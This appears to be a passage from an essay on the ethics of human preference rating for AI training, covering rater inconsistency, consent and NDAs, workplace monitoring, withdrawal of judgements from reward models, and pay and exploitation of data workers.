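The argument so far depends on raters having the preferences they state. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, by Ghafouri and colleagues, argues that developers should check whether they do before deciding how to combine their answers. The paper draws on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same policy question months apart gave two almost unrelated answers. He called such answers non-attitudes. Later researchers found that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations come to mind. For instance, they choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90 per cent survival rate than when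 told that it has a 10 per cent death rate.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in AI training data. They searched PluriHarms and another data set, PRISM, in which people scored chatbot answers, for cases where one person had scored very similar material at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The scores were that far apart in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 per cent). One PRISM rater saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a friendly greeting on three occasions, and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms rater gave the maximum harm score to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to another request with the same meaning.

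The totals behind these examples need careful reading. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs involved identical answers, and a person may reasonably score two similar answers differently. In 44 of those 65 pairs, the answers also came from the same model. The researchers sorted these 44 by hand and judged that 25 were non-attitudes, 14 were constructed preferences, four were errors such as careless reading, and one was a real but unsettled view. They had picked these cases for being inconsistent, so the result doesn't mean that most ratings are non-attitudes. In PluriHarms, when two requests had the same meaning but different wording, raters' scores were within 15 points of each other 71 per cent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 per cent of the time. That result comes from only three pairs of requests, and one researcher decided which requests were equivalent.

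Both data sets also consist of scores, whereas reward models usually learn from comparisons. Someone who gives an answer 87 one day and 54 another day might still prefer it to the same alternative both times. So comparisons could be more stable than these scores, though they could also be unstable when two answers are nearly equal in quality.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping inconsistent raters changes 18.6 per cent of verdicts on harm, but this finding is weaker than it sounds. For this test, they judged consistency by how much a person's scores varied among prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, compared with a random selection of prompts, not by whether the person answered the same question in the same way. A rater who carefully separated mild requests from severe ones on the same theme could therefore look inconsistent.

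The researchers then simulated panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above the middle of the scale. Compared with panels drawn from everybody, panels of the more consistent raters reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of the less consistent raters reversed it on 11. With such small panels, chance alone would probably reverse some close verdicts. The two groups differed more clearly in their harm scores, which were about 13 points higher on average among the more consistent half. But stricter scores don't show that these raters' preferences are more genuine.

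### If raters make up their answers on the spot

A rater's answer can be information about her even if she had no preference until someone asked. Psychologists who study the effects of wording want to know how people respond, and the responses are information about those people even when they have no settled opinions. A rater whose choice depends on the wording is in much the same position as their subjects, because her choice shows how she reacted to what the developer showed her.

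There is also nothing wrong with forming a judgement on the spot. A teacher marking an essay has no opinion of it until she reads it. A rater applying written standards is also supposed to work out her judgement as she goes, and what matters is whether she does it well.

The problem arises when a developer presents such answers as evidence of what people value. The developer chose the question, its wording and the order of the answers, so it may have helped create the preference it claims to have found. That weakens the argument that a chatbot deserves trust because it reflects what the public wants.

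A non-attitude is even less useful. We learn little from the three scores for the greeting about either the greeting or the rater, except that she was willing to fill in the box. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest letting raters answer "unsure" without penalty. They also estimate that repeating 5 per cent of the items to check for consistency would add $250 to a $5,000 project. An "unsure" button would improve the data and respect the rater's judgement, since a competent judge can conclude that she has no view.

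### How often AI researchers report an ethics review

Researchers who use crowdworkers seldom mention a review board. Shmueli and colleagues, cited by Kaushik and colleagues, counted 703 papers from leading language technology conferences between 2015 and 2020 that used crowdworkers. Only 14 of them, or 2 per cent, reported that a board had reviewed the work or declared it exempt.

*The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (Hawkins and Mittelstadt, 2023) compares AI papers with papers in psychology and in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. It looks separately at papers for which researchers collected new data from crowdworkers and papers for which they studied the workers' behaviour. The table shows how many papers in each group reported an ethics review.

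| Where the papers appeared | All papers using crowdworkers | Studies of behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, an AI conference (2018–21) | 10% (15 of 143) | 45% (10 of 22) |
| ICLR, an AI conference (2018–22; behaviour to 2021) | 5% (6 of 128) | 0% (0 of 9) |
| Springer's AI journals (2018–21) | 11% (31 of 275) | 24% (23 of 95) |
| CHI, a human–computer interaction conference (2022) | 42% (28 of 66) | 47% (23 of 49) |
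| Springer's psychology journals (2021) | 72% (193 of 268) | 73% (186 of 254) |

The comparison in the first column is not quite fair to AI researchers. Nearly all the psychologists were studying their participants' behaviour, while about 70 per cent of the papers at the two AI conferences had people evaluate something, often a model's output. If Kaushik and colleagues are right, many of those papers had no human subjects and needed no review.

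The second column is harder to excuse, because people whose behaviour is being studied are clearly subjects. NeurIPS comes close to CHI, but ICLR and the AI journals are well behind, and all of them are far behind psychology. Some researchers may have had a review and not mentioned it. In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist that asked about both pay and ethics review. The share of papers reporting pay rose from 12 to 54 per cent, while the share reporting a review rose only from 18 to 19 per cent. This may be because anyone who paid workers can state the rate, but only researchers who sought a review can report one.

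These counts end in 2022 and cover only published research. They can't show how companies treat the raters behind their commercial chatbots.

### Different rules for the same use of judgement

Kaushik and colleagues conclude that review boards should protect workers who are research subjects, and that employment and workplace-safety rules should protect the rest, who may also be at risk. In one of their examples, researchers asked crowdworkers to provoke a chatbot into saying unsafe things. The information was about the chatbot, so the workers may not have been subjects, although their task was surely more unpleasant than answering an exempt survey about soup. Whether information is from a worker or about a worker is therefore a poor guide to who is likely to be harmed.

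One difficulty with this conclusion is that employment rules may not cover everyone who needs them. As Hawkins and Mittelstadt note, crowdworkers often have no employment contract, so a rater could legally be neither a research subject nor an employee. That is a good reason to extend labour protection to her. Calling her a research subject would be an awkward substitute, because review boards don't set wages or settle disputes about rejected work. If her task counted as a harmless survey, it would probably also be exempt from most research rules.

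The developer uses the rater's judgement whichever rules apply. A rater has to read code and reason about it to decide which program runs, and she has to read two poems and form an opinion to decide which she prefers. Giving a blood sample requires no such judgement. So asking a rater what she likes doesn't by itself reduce her to a data source, even if the law would class her as a subject.

Being part of the team doesn't guarantee good treatment either. The seabird volunteers supplied information about birds, not about themselves, yet on Kleingeld's account the organisers used them merely as a means. A survey respondent supplies information about herself, but she isn't used merely as a means if she knows what her answers are for and gives them freely.

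The distinction matters more for what happens to the data afterwards. If a rater has checked code, another team can reuse her checks without learning anything private about her. But if she has spent months choosing between answers about religion and abortion, her choices may reveal a lot about her beliefs, so she has a much stronger reason to want a say in who analyses the data.

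## What raters know and agree to

Reiheld and Gay use Faden and Beauchamp's standard of consent, which requires substantial understanding, the absence of coercion, intention and authorisation. Paid raters have nearly always accepted some written terms, so the question in their case is how far that acceptance meets these conditions.

### What raters know about the client and the purpose

A rater might want to know who the client is, which model she is helping to train, what the task is for and what will happen to her judgements later, but many don't even know the client. The journalist Tatiana Dias, who spent a year mapping the platforms that supply this work, reports in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (2026) that job listings very commonly omit the final client and identify a project only by a brief description or a nickname. For example, a project called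 "Spoofy Doo" on the platform Telus paid people in Egypt $50 to record videos that imitated security-camera footage, and Dias could not find out who the client was.

The purpose of the work can be just as unclear to raters. In September 2025 the Guardian reported on people who rate the answers of Google's chatbot Gemini through the contractor GlobalLogic. One worker told the newspaper, "We had no idea where it was going," as quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*.

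The raters probably had some idea of their work's purpose, because comparing chatbot answers makes much of it clear. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces the Guardian's text, in which raters correct mistakes and steer the chatbot away from harmful answers. Anyone who does this for a week can tell that the work is meant to improve a chatbot, but not which product or later model their judgements will shape, or who will use it.

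Workers in other kinds of data work are told much less. In February 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that Appen, a large data-work company, had worked for a secretive US military unit code-named Big Safari. According to the Pulitzer Center copy of the report, the unit installs the technology in surveillance planes that can intercept communications from 150 miles away. Kauffman (2026) writes in *Done Data Work?* that many of the workers were in Kenya and did not know they were working for the American military. One former Appen worker said the company was "secretive about the ultimate goal".

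These accounts describe particular projects, and none measures how many raters know their client, but the companies' own conduct makes them easy to believe. Silva notes in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that outside platforms are "responsible for engaging and managing data workers" on its projects, so the raters deal with a different company from the one that knows what their judgements are for.

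American data workers describe long chains of subcontractors in a report from their union, CWA. An explanation could get lost in such a chain without anyone deciding to hide it. Reporters investigated Mindrift, a platform whose workers refine chatbot answers. Writing for GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, they concluded instead that the opacity was "by design".

Clients have a commercial reason for secrecy, because a data company can learn a lot about what they are building. When Meta agreed to buy 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI in June 2025, Google quickly announced that it would stop using Scale AI, reportedly to keep Meta from learning about Google's strategy and priorities. Commercial secrecy is a good reason to withhold a client's name or the details of an unreleased product, but a poor reason to withhold the fact that the client is an army.

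Explaining a task can take only one sentence. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on recovering a language model's instructions from its internal activity (unrelated to the PRISM data set), told its annotators that the labels would be used to calibrate a scoring guide and an AI judge. But these annotators belonged to a related laboratory and knew the field, so they could easily understand the explanation and ask for more.

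Raters also need to know what they will have to look at. *Locating Risk* (2025), a study of people who design tasks involving violent or disturbing material, finds that these designers have no standard procedure for warning workers or asking for their consent. A rater may therefore get a careful warning on one project and none on the next.

### What confidentiality terms forbid

Workers who accept a task often have to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and Dias adds that the training materials are confidential too. Under one of Appen's terms, workers must not discuss confidential information in groups or chats outside the company's own channels. A worker can still ask Appen who the client is, but the term discourages her from asking another worker, who may be more willing to answer. Dias did her research by joining the groups where workers help one another with tasks, so many people evidently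 ignore such rules.

Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee (2025), two researchers connected with the labour-rights organisation Equidem, describe a more fearful workforce in *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence*. Of the data labellers and content moderators Equidem approached, 75 of 105 in Colombia and 68 of 110 in Kenya declined to speak. Organisers and union leaders blamed NDAs. Some workers may have had other reasons, such as lack of time or distrust of researchers, but fear of the agreements also recurs in the interviews Equidem did get. Onyango, a Kenyan labeller, said he could not tell his family anything about his work because of what he had signed.

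Jacobin's *The Hidden Human Cost of AI Moderation* (2025) quotes a Colombian content moderator who signed an NDA and "didn't think twice at the time". The moderator now has nightmares about the material and fears that discussing it in therapy would breach the agreement. It might not, since companies usually justify NDAs as protection for trade secrets. But someone who can't tell whether an agreement allows them to talk to a therapist did not substantially understand it when they signed. Moderators see far worse material than most people who compare chatbot answers, so their distress is a poor guide to the average rater's, but raters could easily share their confusion about what they signed.

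### Whether raters can refuse

Reiheld and Gay hold that consent is not genuine if a person cannot refuse without penalty, or if somebody has arranged her choices so that only one is reasonable. Most paid raters apply for the work and can leave it. Economic pressure may still push them to accept it, but that fits better in the discussion of pay.

A rater who turns down a project loses the chance to earn money from it, but that loss is not a penalty. The platform would be penalizing her if it then withheld money she had already earned or shut her out of unrelated projects.

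Raters who agreed freely can also become afraid later. Silva cites reports that GlobalLogic dismissed workers on Gemini who had raised concerns about pay and conditions. Those workers were not asking what their judgements were for, but a colleague who heard about the dismissals might well decide not to ask about anything. She would then stay ignorant because she was afraid, which makes the condition about coercion hard to separate from the one about understanding.

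Raters can also meet one of the two conditions without the other. *PRISM*'s annotators knew what their labels were for, but they labelled as part of their regular duties. Refusing might have been more awkward for them than for a freelancer who knew nothing about the purpose but could skip the task.

### Intention and authorisation

Paid raters easily satisfy the condition about intention, because they compare chatbot answers on purpose. But someone can do one thing intentionally and, by the same act, do something else that she does not intend. An Appen worker who completed a task for Big Safari meant to complete it, but she did not mean to help a military unit she had never heard of.

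Authorising is more specific still, because it means giving somebody permission to do something. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) describes a fairly careful way of getting permission from people hired through the freelance site Upwork. The job offer described the task and the data the researchers would collect. An attached agreement explained the possible uses in detail and stated that anyone who accepted the offer also accepted the agreement.

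This is much better than a nickname and an NDA. However, a freelancer can accept a job without opening the attachment, and the researchers' organisation uses the same agreement for all its annotation projects on Upwork. Asking people to agree separately to each use of their data would give better evidence that they had authorised it, and would let them accept the work but refuse a particular use.

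### Agreeing to be monitored

Selling her judgements does not mean a rater has agreed to let a platform record how she works. Reiheld and Gay make the same distinction for volunteers. In October 2026, a dispute over this kind of monitoring reached European regulators.

On 27 October the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, the American company that runs the platform Outlier. According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, more than 900,000 freelancers use Outlier to write prompts, rank answers and do similar work. The complaints went to data protection authorities in France, Italy and the Netherlands, with two more in Austria, and noyb brought each on behalf of an individual worker. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, sets out their three grievances under the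 GDPR, the European Union's data protection law:

- **Trackers.** noyb alleges that Outlier's site sends information about workers to outside companies, including TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, while they work. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) adds that, according to the French complaint, an analytics tool logged a worker's cursor movements and typing.
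- **Identity checks.** Workers allegedly have to prove who they are again and again through a company called Persona, with images of their identity documents and video of their faces.
- **Requests for data.** noyb says that four workers asked Scale AI for the personal data it held on them and received no answer.

The complaints build on a report by two of noyb's partners, the research group DiPLab and the technical collective Reversing.Works. The two groups interviewed 35 people and identified 16 tracking tools. According to IrpiMedia's *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026), they concluded that Outlier passed data to other companies without adequate notice or valid consent.

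Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" on 28 October. It said that it discloses its practices, that contributors agree to them, and that it monitors work to prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and pay people accurately. No regulator had found wrongdoing when *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reviewed the case on 3 November, and none seems to have ruled since.

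The claim about disclosure has some support. Scale AI states in Outlier's March 2026 privacy policy that it may collect selfies, facial measurements and activity records, and that it shares personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing. A worker who read the policy closely would have learned about much of what noyb complains of, but she might not have expected it. A lawyer for noyb asked why LinkedIn or Facebook should "know which tasks you're working on".

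The claim about consent is harder to assess. On some projects, Scale AI takes a screenshot of the worker's screen about once a minute, which can capture private messages or other tabs. If its software detects a violation, she may lose her account or her pay. In a notice of August 2026, the company states that its legal basis for this monitoring under the GDPR is "legitimate interests", not consent. That basis requires a company to weigh its needs against people's rights. The notice does not flatly contradict the company's public reply, because a worker still has to activate the tool herself and may be agreeing to it in the everyday sense. It also covers only this tool, not the trackers or the face checks.

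The ethical question depends more on what happens when a worker refuses. Scale AI says a worker who refuses screen monitoring cannot do paid sessions on projects that require it but can still work on others. The recording therefore depends on her agreement, whichever legal basis the company chooses, and she has a real choice as long as there is enough unmonitored work. If noyb is right about the trackers, they would be much harder to defend, because they would have run in the background without valid consent, and a worker who had never heard of them could not have refused them. Her agreement to rank answers would not cover them either, since ranking answers does not require telling an advertising network what she is doing.

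### Taking a judgement back

People can usually withdraw their consent. A rater can stop working, but her past judgements are difficult to remove once a developer has used them to train a reward model.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a reward model starts with equal scores for two answers, A and B. Each time a rater picks A, the software widens the gap between the scores by the probability the model had given B. That probability starts at 0.5, so the first rater to pick A widens the gap to 0.5. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives B a probability of about 0.38, so a second rater who picks A widens the gap by 0.38, to 0.88.

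If the rater who went first withdraws and the developer subtracts the 0.5 that her choice added, the gap falls to 0.38. But if she had never taken part, the other rater's choice would have moved the gap by 0.5. Her choice changed the effect of the other rater's, so subtracting her contribution does not remove all her influence.

In a real reward model, each judgement adjusts a huge number of values that are used to compute every score, so it also affects the scores of answers the rater never saw. To remove the judgement completely, the developer would have to delete it, retrain the reward model and then retrain the chatbot. Few companies would do this to remove one judgement that cost them about a dollar.

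A volunteer's classification is easier to remove from a catalogue. If the Moon Mappers team has kept the individual marks, it can delete one person's circles, run the program again and publish a corrected version. A crater that had only the minimum of nine circles, including one of that person's, would drop out, and the other craters would stay. But the team can't recall copies that other scientists have downloaded, or undo papers that relied on the old catalogue. Withdrawal is therefore incomplete in both cases, though the team can correct its own catalogue with little work.

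European privacy disputes have already raised this problem for other kinds of data. Fortune (2024) reported in August that noyb had accused the social network X of "irreversibly feeding" the personal data of more than 60 million Europeans into its Grok AI. In December, Fortune (2024) reported that, under new guidelines from European regulators, companies that trained models on illegally collected personal data may struggle to comply with the law. A preference judgement may not count as personal data if nobody can link it to the rater. If somebody can, deleting the stored record would largely protect the rater's privacy even if the model stayed the same.

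A single judgement will rarely make a noticeable difference to a chatbot, so most raters lose little if they cannot withdraw one. Being unable to withdraw matters more to a rater who discovers that she has helped a project she objects to. Developers could tell raters how long they have to withdraw their judgements before training begins. They also have more reason to explain the project's purpose beforehand, because a rater who learns it later can do little about it.

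### Agreeing to the task or to the end

Many people would say that a worker only has to consent to the task itself. A machinist can cut a bolt without knowing whether it will be used in a bookshelf or an aircraft seat, and a courier can deliver a sealed parcel without knowing what is inside. A rater who knows what she will have to do, what she may see and what she will earn seems to know as much as they do.

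Some accounts of mere use support this view. On Parfit's account, an employer does not treat its workers as mere tools if its concern for them limits what it does to them, even if it tells them very little. On Fahmy's, silence counts against an employer only if it owes its workers an explanation, and most employers don't seem to owe one for every task.

Kleingeld's account supports the opposite view, because it requires genuine consent to the user's purpose. O'Neill's test supports it too, since nobody can refuse to serve a purpose she has never heard of. The sociologist Milagros Miceli, whom Dias interviewed, thinks all data workers should know who they work for and how much profit their work generates. Reiheld and Gay ask for much the same on behalf of volunteers.

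The courier meets this demand even though she doesn't know what is in the parcels. She knows that they are sealed, and she has agreed to carry things she has not seen for people she has not met. A rater can likewise agree to help an unnamed company with an unspecified chatbot, and her consent is genuine if the platform is open about what it is leaving out. But the courier has not agreed to carry a gun in a box marked "books". A person can therefore consent to the purpose of her work even when much about it is kept secret, provided that nobody creates or relies on a false impression.

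A platform can mislead workers by staying silent as well as by lying. Someone who accepts a task for "the client" will probably picture an ordinary technology company. If the platform knows that the client is a military unit and that some workers would refuse the task if told, it is relying on their mistake, much as the seabird organisers relied on their volunteers' ignorance of the sale. It could correct the mistake by telling workers that the work is for military use, without naming the client. Platforms could do the same for surveillance and other uses that a fair number of people would refuse to support.

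By this standard, not telling a rater which chatbot company she compares answers for does not by itself use her merely as a means, as long as she knows she hasn't been told. The objection is much stronger when a platform hides what kind of use raters' work is for, or monitors them in ways they have no reason to expect.

Volunteers are owed more explanation of the purpose of their work than paid raters are. A rater who never learns the purpose still gets paid, but a volunteer who gives up her evening to help science gets nothing else in return if her work does not help. When CosmoQuest tested its site without the explanatory text, all the visitors understood that their data would be used for something. Knowing that much is not enough for someone who takes part because of the purpose, though it might be enough for someone who knowingly accepts a vaguely described job for the money.

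Raters can care about the purpose of their work even when they do it for the wages. A pacifist may take a rating job only to pay the rent and still refuse to work on weapons. She needs to know whether a project involves weapons for the same reason a volunteer would, and an NDA may make it harder for her to find out.

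## Whether payment settles the matter

Kant saw nothing wrong with hiring people. Kleingeld cites an example from Kant's lectures on natural law in which you use a mason to build a house and the mason uses you to earn money. Kant gave those lectures while writing the book that contains the formula of humanity. He also told his students that when he makes a contract with a servant, the servant "must also will it", and he later wrote that servants keep the right to withdraw consent and end the contract.

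A paid rater seems to be in the same position as the mason. The developer uses her to improve a chatbot, but she also uses the developer for a purpose of her own, paying her rent. She gets what she came for and can leave. Reiheld and Gay worry about projects that give volunteers nothing back, but a paid rater gets a regular wage. If the mason has no complaint, she seems to have none either.

Payment is a good answer to the complaint about missing benefit, but it doesn't make up for missing information. If the seabird organisers had paid their volunteers $20 an evening, the volunteers still wouldn't have known about the sale. Even a rater who knows what her judgements are for and accepts the job might still object that the terms are unfair, that she had no reasonable alternative, or that she is helping to build her own replacement.

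### Deals that benefit both sides

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer wrote about exploitation that leaves both people better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. She gains from the deal, but less than she would have at a fair price.

It is hard to say what makes a price fair. Suppose an hour of a worker's time is worth $10 to her employer, she needs at least $2 to survive, and the employer pays her $3. Of the $8 they gain together, the employer gets $7 and the worker $1. An equal split would require a wage of $6. But in the desert case, requiring an equal split would have the strange implication that the hiker is exploiting the water seller, because if she values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9 per cent of the gain from the sale.

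Wertheimer asks instead what the price would be in a competitive market where both sides were informed and neither was under undue pressure. For rating, that would mean several platforms bidding for the same people, and raters who knew what each one paid and could afford to wait for a better offer. Wertheimer's test covers only the deal itself and, as Kuyumcuoğlu notes in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, leaves out how well off the two sides are otherwise. If millions of people can compare two chatbot answers, competition might keep the price very low even when everyone is well informed. Ruth Sample, one of Wertheimer's critics, thinks a fair deal has to leave people able to meet their basic needs. That standard is hard to apply to someone buying a single apple from a stall, but it makes reasonable sense for wages.

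Defenders of low-paid work have a serious reply, which philosophers call the non-worseness claim. A developer doesn't owe any particular person a job, so it wouldn't wrong her by not offering one. If it offers her $3 an hour and she accepts, she is better off, so defenders argue that hiring her can't wrong her either. The claim applies only if the developer is free not to deal with her, both sides gain and consent, and the deal harms nobody else.

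This argument is weak because it compares low pay only with no job. A company that needs preference judgements can also pay more for them, and in the example it could pay $6 an hour and still gain $4. Low pay can be unfair even if it leaves raters better off than no job would, just as a host who had no duty to invite a neighbour to dinner still treats her badly by serving her leftovers while everyone else eats the roast.

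Most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt the non-worseness claim. If underpaying poor people is wrong and, as the claim implies, ignoring them is no better, then perhaps ignoring them is worse than we thought. The argument is more convincing as a warning about remedies, because a ban on badly paid rating could leave raters with no income from it.

Benjamin Ferguson argues against the common view that unfair pay explains what is wrong with sweatshops. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had earlier held that an exploiter must also believe, or be at fault for not believing, that the gain wrongs the other person. This condition matters in AI because a developer that hires raters through a long chain of subcontractors may not know what they earn, though it could easily ask.

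### What raters earn

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025) has the most detailed recent figures for the United States. The union, a branch of the Communications Workers of America, produced the study with TechEquity, an advocacy group, and published it on 30 September. Between April and July, they surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each.

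They tested the survey on union members, then posted it on social media and passed it around workers' networks. People with grievances were probably more likely to see it and answer. The union also wants to organise these workers, so it has an interest in showing that their conditions are bad. Respondents included content writers and moderators as well as people who rate chatbot answers. The percentages are therefore good evidence that certain problems exist, but a weak guide to how common they are among raters.

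Respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. The median hourly wage was $14.60 for part-time employees, $21 for full-time employees and about the same for independent contractors, who have no legal right to a minimum wage or overtime. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance.

The hourly rate also leaves out a lot of unpaid time. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent said their employers paid them when there were no tasks. Someone on the median wage and hours earns $435 a week. If she also waits eight hours without pay, she earns $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour.

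Many employers don't pay for preparation either. Training was unpaid for 26 per cent of respondents and for 56 per cent of the contractors among them. Qualifying tests were unpaid for 53 per cent of respondents, and a worker can pass a test and still get no tasks. A rater at the contractor Telus described a timer that allowed five minutes to check a video, regardless of its length. If he took ten minutes, he said, he was paid for five.

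The union's findings on unpaid time fit earlier evidence from poorer countries. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study in which workers in the Global South averaged 22.7 hours a week on a platform, 7.8 of them unpaid. AlgorithmWatch campaigns on the social effects of automation, but it did not conduct the study.

Unpaid time is partly a problem of consent. A rater who accepts $15 an hour has not agreed to the $11.76 she earns once unpaid waiting is counted, unless she knew about the waiting when she took the job.

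In Kenya, workers have formed the Data Labelers Association to campaign for better pay and mental health care and against strict NDAs. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that many of the workers the association represents earn only a few dollars a day. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day labelling pornography before starting a second job posing as AI companions in sexual conversations with strangers. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. According to an AFP report in Dawn, *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), the association had 800 members in October 2025 and was preparing a code of conduct for the platforms.

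According to the same report, Remotasks, a subsidiary of Scale AI, pays about one US cent for tasks that can take several hours. The association's vice-president, Ephantus Kanyugi, likened this to "modern slavery". Scale AI told AFP that it pays at least the minimum wage in the countries where it operates. The one-cent figure and Scale AI's claim can't both be true of the same tasks. Neither side is neutral, because the association is trying to win members and concessions, and Scale AI is defending itself against lawsuits over pay. Much of the work the association's officers describe is labelling images or moderating content, which may pay differently from comparing chatbot answers.

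At the other end of the pay scale, experts can earn more from rating than many do in their own professions. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects advertised rates from the platforms' public job boards, and on 4 December 2026 it covered 3,988 open roles. For law, medicine and finance jobs open to US residents, the median advertised rate was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. For a typical kind of work, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying. AITraining.jobs is a job board, so it benefits when people find this work attractive. The advertised rates may also be higher than what people earn once time spent waiting for tasks is counted.

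The table shows how far apart raters and other data workers are.

| Workers | Pay | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A Venezuelan labeller in Colombia | 5 to 25 US cents a task | Dawn, 2025 |
| Data labellers in Kenya | Often a few dollars a day | Koebler, 2026 |
| US data workers | $15 an hour | Median in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 2025 |
| Experts on the platform Outlier | $30 to $50 an hour | Job listings reported by Dawn, 2025 |
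| US law, medicine and finance experts at Surge AI | $300 an hour | Median advertised rate, AITraining.jobs, December 2026 |

These differences don't by themselves prove exploitation. Surgeons can earn more than bookkeepers in any market, and AITraining.jobs puts both in one category. John Locke, who wrote about fair prices in 1661, thought a merchant could charge more for corn in a town with a famine than in one without. But he condemned charging the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually cost £100. A platform that pays the going rate in Nairobi would pass Locke's test, even if that rate is very low, but one that offers a worker less than her colleagues because she is desperate would fail it.

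The gap between platforms that recruit in the same country is more suspicious. For medicine and nursing alone, the median advertised rate ranged from $37 at one platform to $180 at another. Some of the difference may reflect more demanding work or rarer specialities. But if a nurse takes the $37 job because she has never heard of the other platform, she is not getting the price she would get in Wertheimer's well-informed market.

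### When need leaves only one choice

Good hourly pay doesn't mean that a worker could easily have turned the job down. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes a writer it calls Katya, who went into content marketing for a stable career and lost her work to ChatGPT. She was still unemployed and needed somewhere to live when she signed up with Mercor, a company that sells training data.

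She enjoyed the work and thought it paid well, though nobody told her whose model she was training. Two days after she started, the project stopped, and a few days later a supervisor announced it was cancelled. She had been saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. Mercor made its next offer on a Sunday, asking her to sign a contract and join an induction call 45 minutes later. She accepted and worked until she could no longer stay awake.

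Katya's case may not be unusual. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes experts paid $150 an hour or more as "expendable", and lists laid-off professionals and underemployed writers among those who do the work. In poorer countries, the pressure comes from the labour market as a whole. GIZ (2026), the German government's development agency, notes that data work is concentrated in places with high youth unemployment and a shortage of other jobs.

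Whether this is coercion depends on the definition. On one common definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses, coercion involves threatening to make someone worse off than if the two parties had never dealt with each other. Mercor made no such threat, since refusing would have left Katya as poor as before.

Reiheld and Gay have a broader idea of coercion, which includes arranging someone's choices so that only one is reasonable. Katya may have had only one reasonable choice, but Mercor had not arranged that, since it had not taken away her old job or set her rent. A lack of alternatives can't be coercive by itself, because then a platform would become more coercive by raising its pay, which makes its offer less reasonable to refuse. Katya's situation at the start is better described as hardship.

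Hardship can still make a deal unfair, but philosophers disagree about whether it matters how the hardship arose. Hillel Steiner thinks a low wage is exploitative only if an earlier injustice made it possible, so a critic would have to show that Katya's loss of work was unjust, not merely unlucky. Robert Goodin thinks it is wrong to press an advantage over vulnerable people whatever made them vulnerable. Goodin's view seems closer to how we judge the water seller in the desert, since we don't ask whose fault it is that the hiker got lost.

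A platform has more power to shape a rater's choices once she has started work. In the union's survey, 70 per cent of respondents said their employers had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive material. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11 per cent said they would lose their jobs if they didn't sign. One former Outlier worker described tasks in which people had two hours to provoke a model into misbehaving, and got nothing if they failed. Scale AI, which runs Outlier, says workers can stop a task whenever they choose, but that freedom is worth much less to someone who would lose two hours' pay by stopping.

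These cases fit Reiheld and Gay's definition much better than Katya's decision to apply does. The platform sets the rule that penalizes refusal, and it could change that rule without fixing the labour market.

### Training a replacement

Some raters think they are training AI to take over human work, whereas Kant's mason does not have to teach a machine to lay bricks. In the union's survey, 36 per cent believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, and 52 per cent believed they were training it to replace other people's. These figures measure belief, not job losses, and some respondents disagreed. One senior rater thought AI could never truly replace their skills.

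Sometimes the job listing states the purpose of the work. InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) reports that Mercor advertised $90 to $150 an hour for experienced financial advisers to help build AI systems that replicate their work. The headline may be alarming because InvestmentNews is a trade publication for people in those jobs, but the description of the task comes from the listing. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) calls this kind of work both "a bonanza" and "bleak".

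An adviser about to retire could share the aim of automating financial advice, but one who plans to earn her living from giving advice for another thirty years could not, if we can't share an aim that would defeat one we refuse to give up. On that reading of Kant, Mercor's client would use the younger adviser merely as a means, however much she earned and however well she understood the project. But the same reading would also make it wrong for two tennis players to try to win the same tournament, so we should hesitate to rely on it here.

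Kleingeld's account gives a more plausible answer. The adviser has to know the purpose and agree to serve it, but she doesn't have to like it. Companies sometimes offer employees who are about to lose their jobs extra money to stay until the end and train their replacements. An employee may accept the money and still resent the reason for it. The company wrongs her in Kleingeld's sense if it pretends that the trainees are there to help her, because then she hasn't agreed to what she is really doing.

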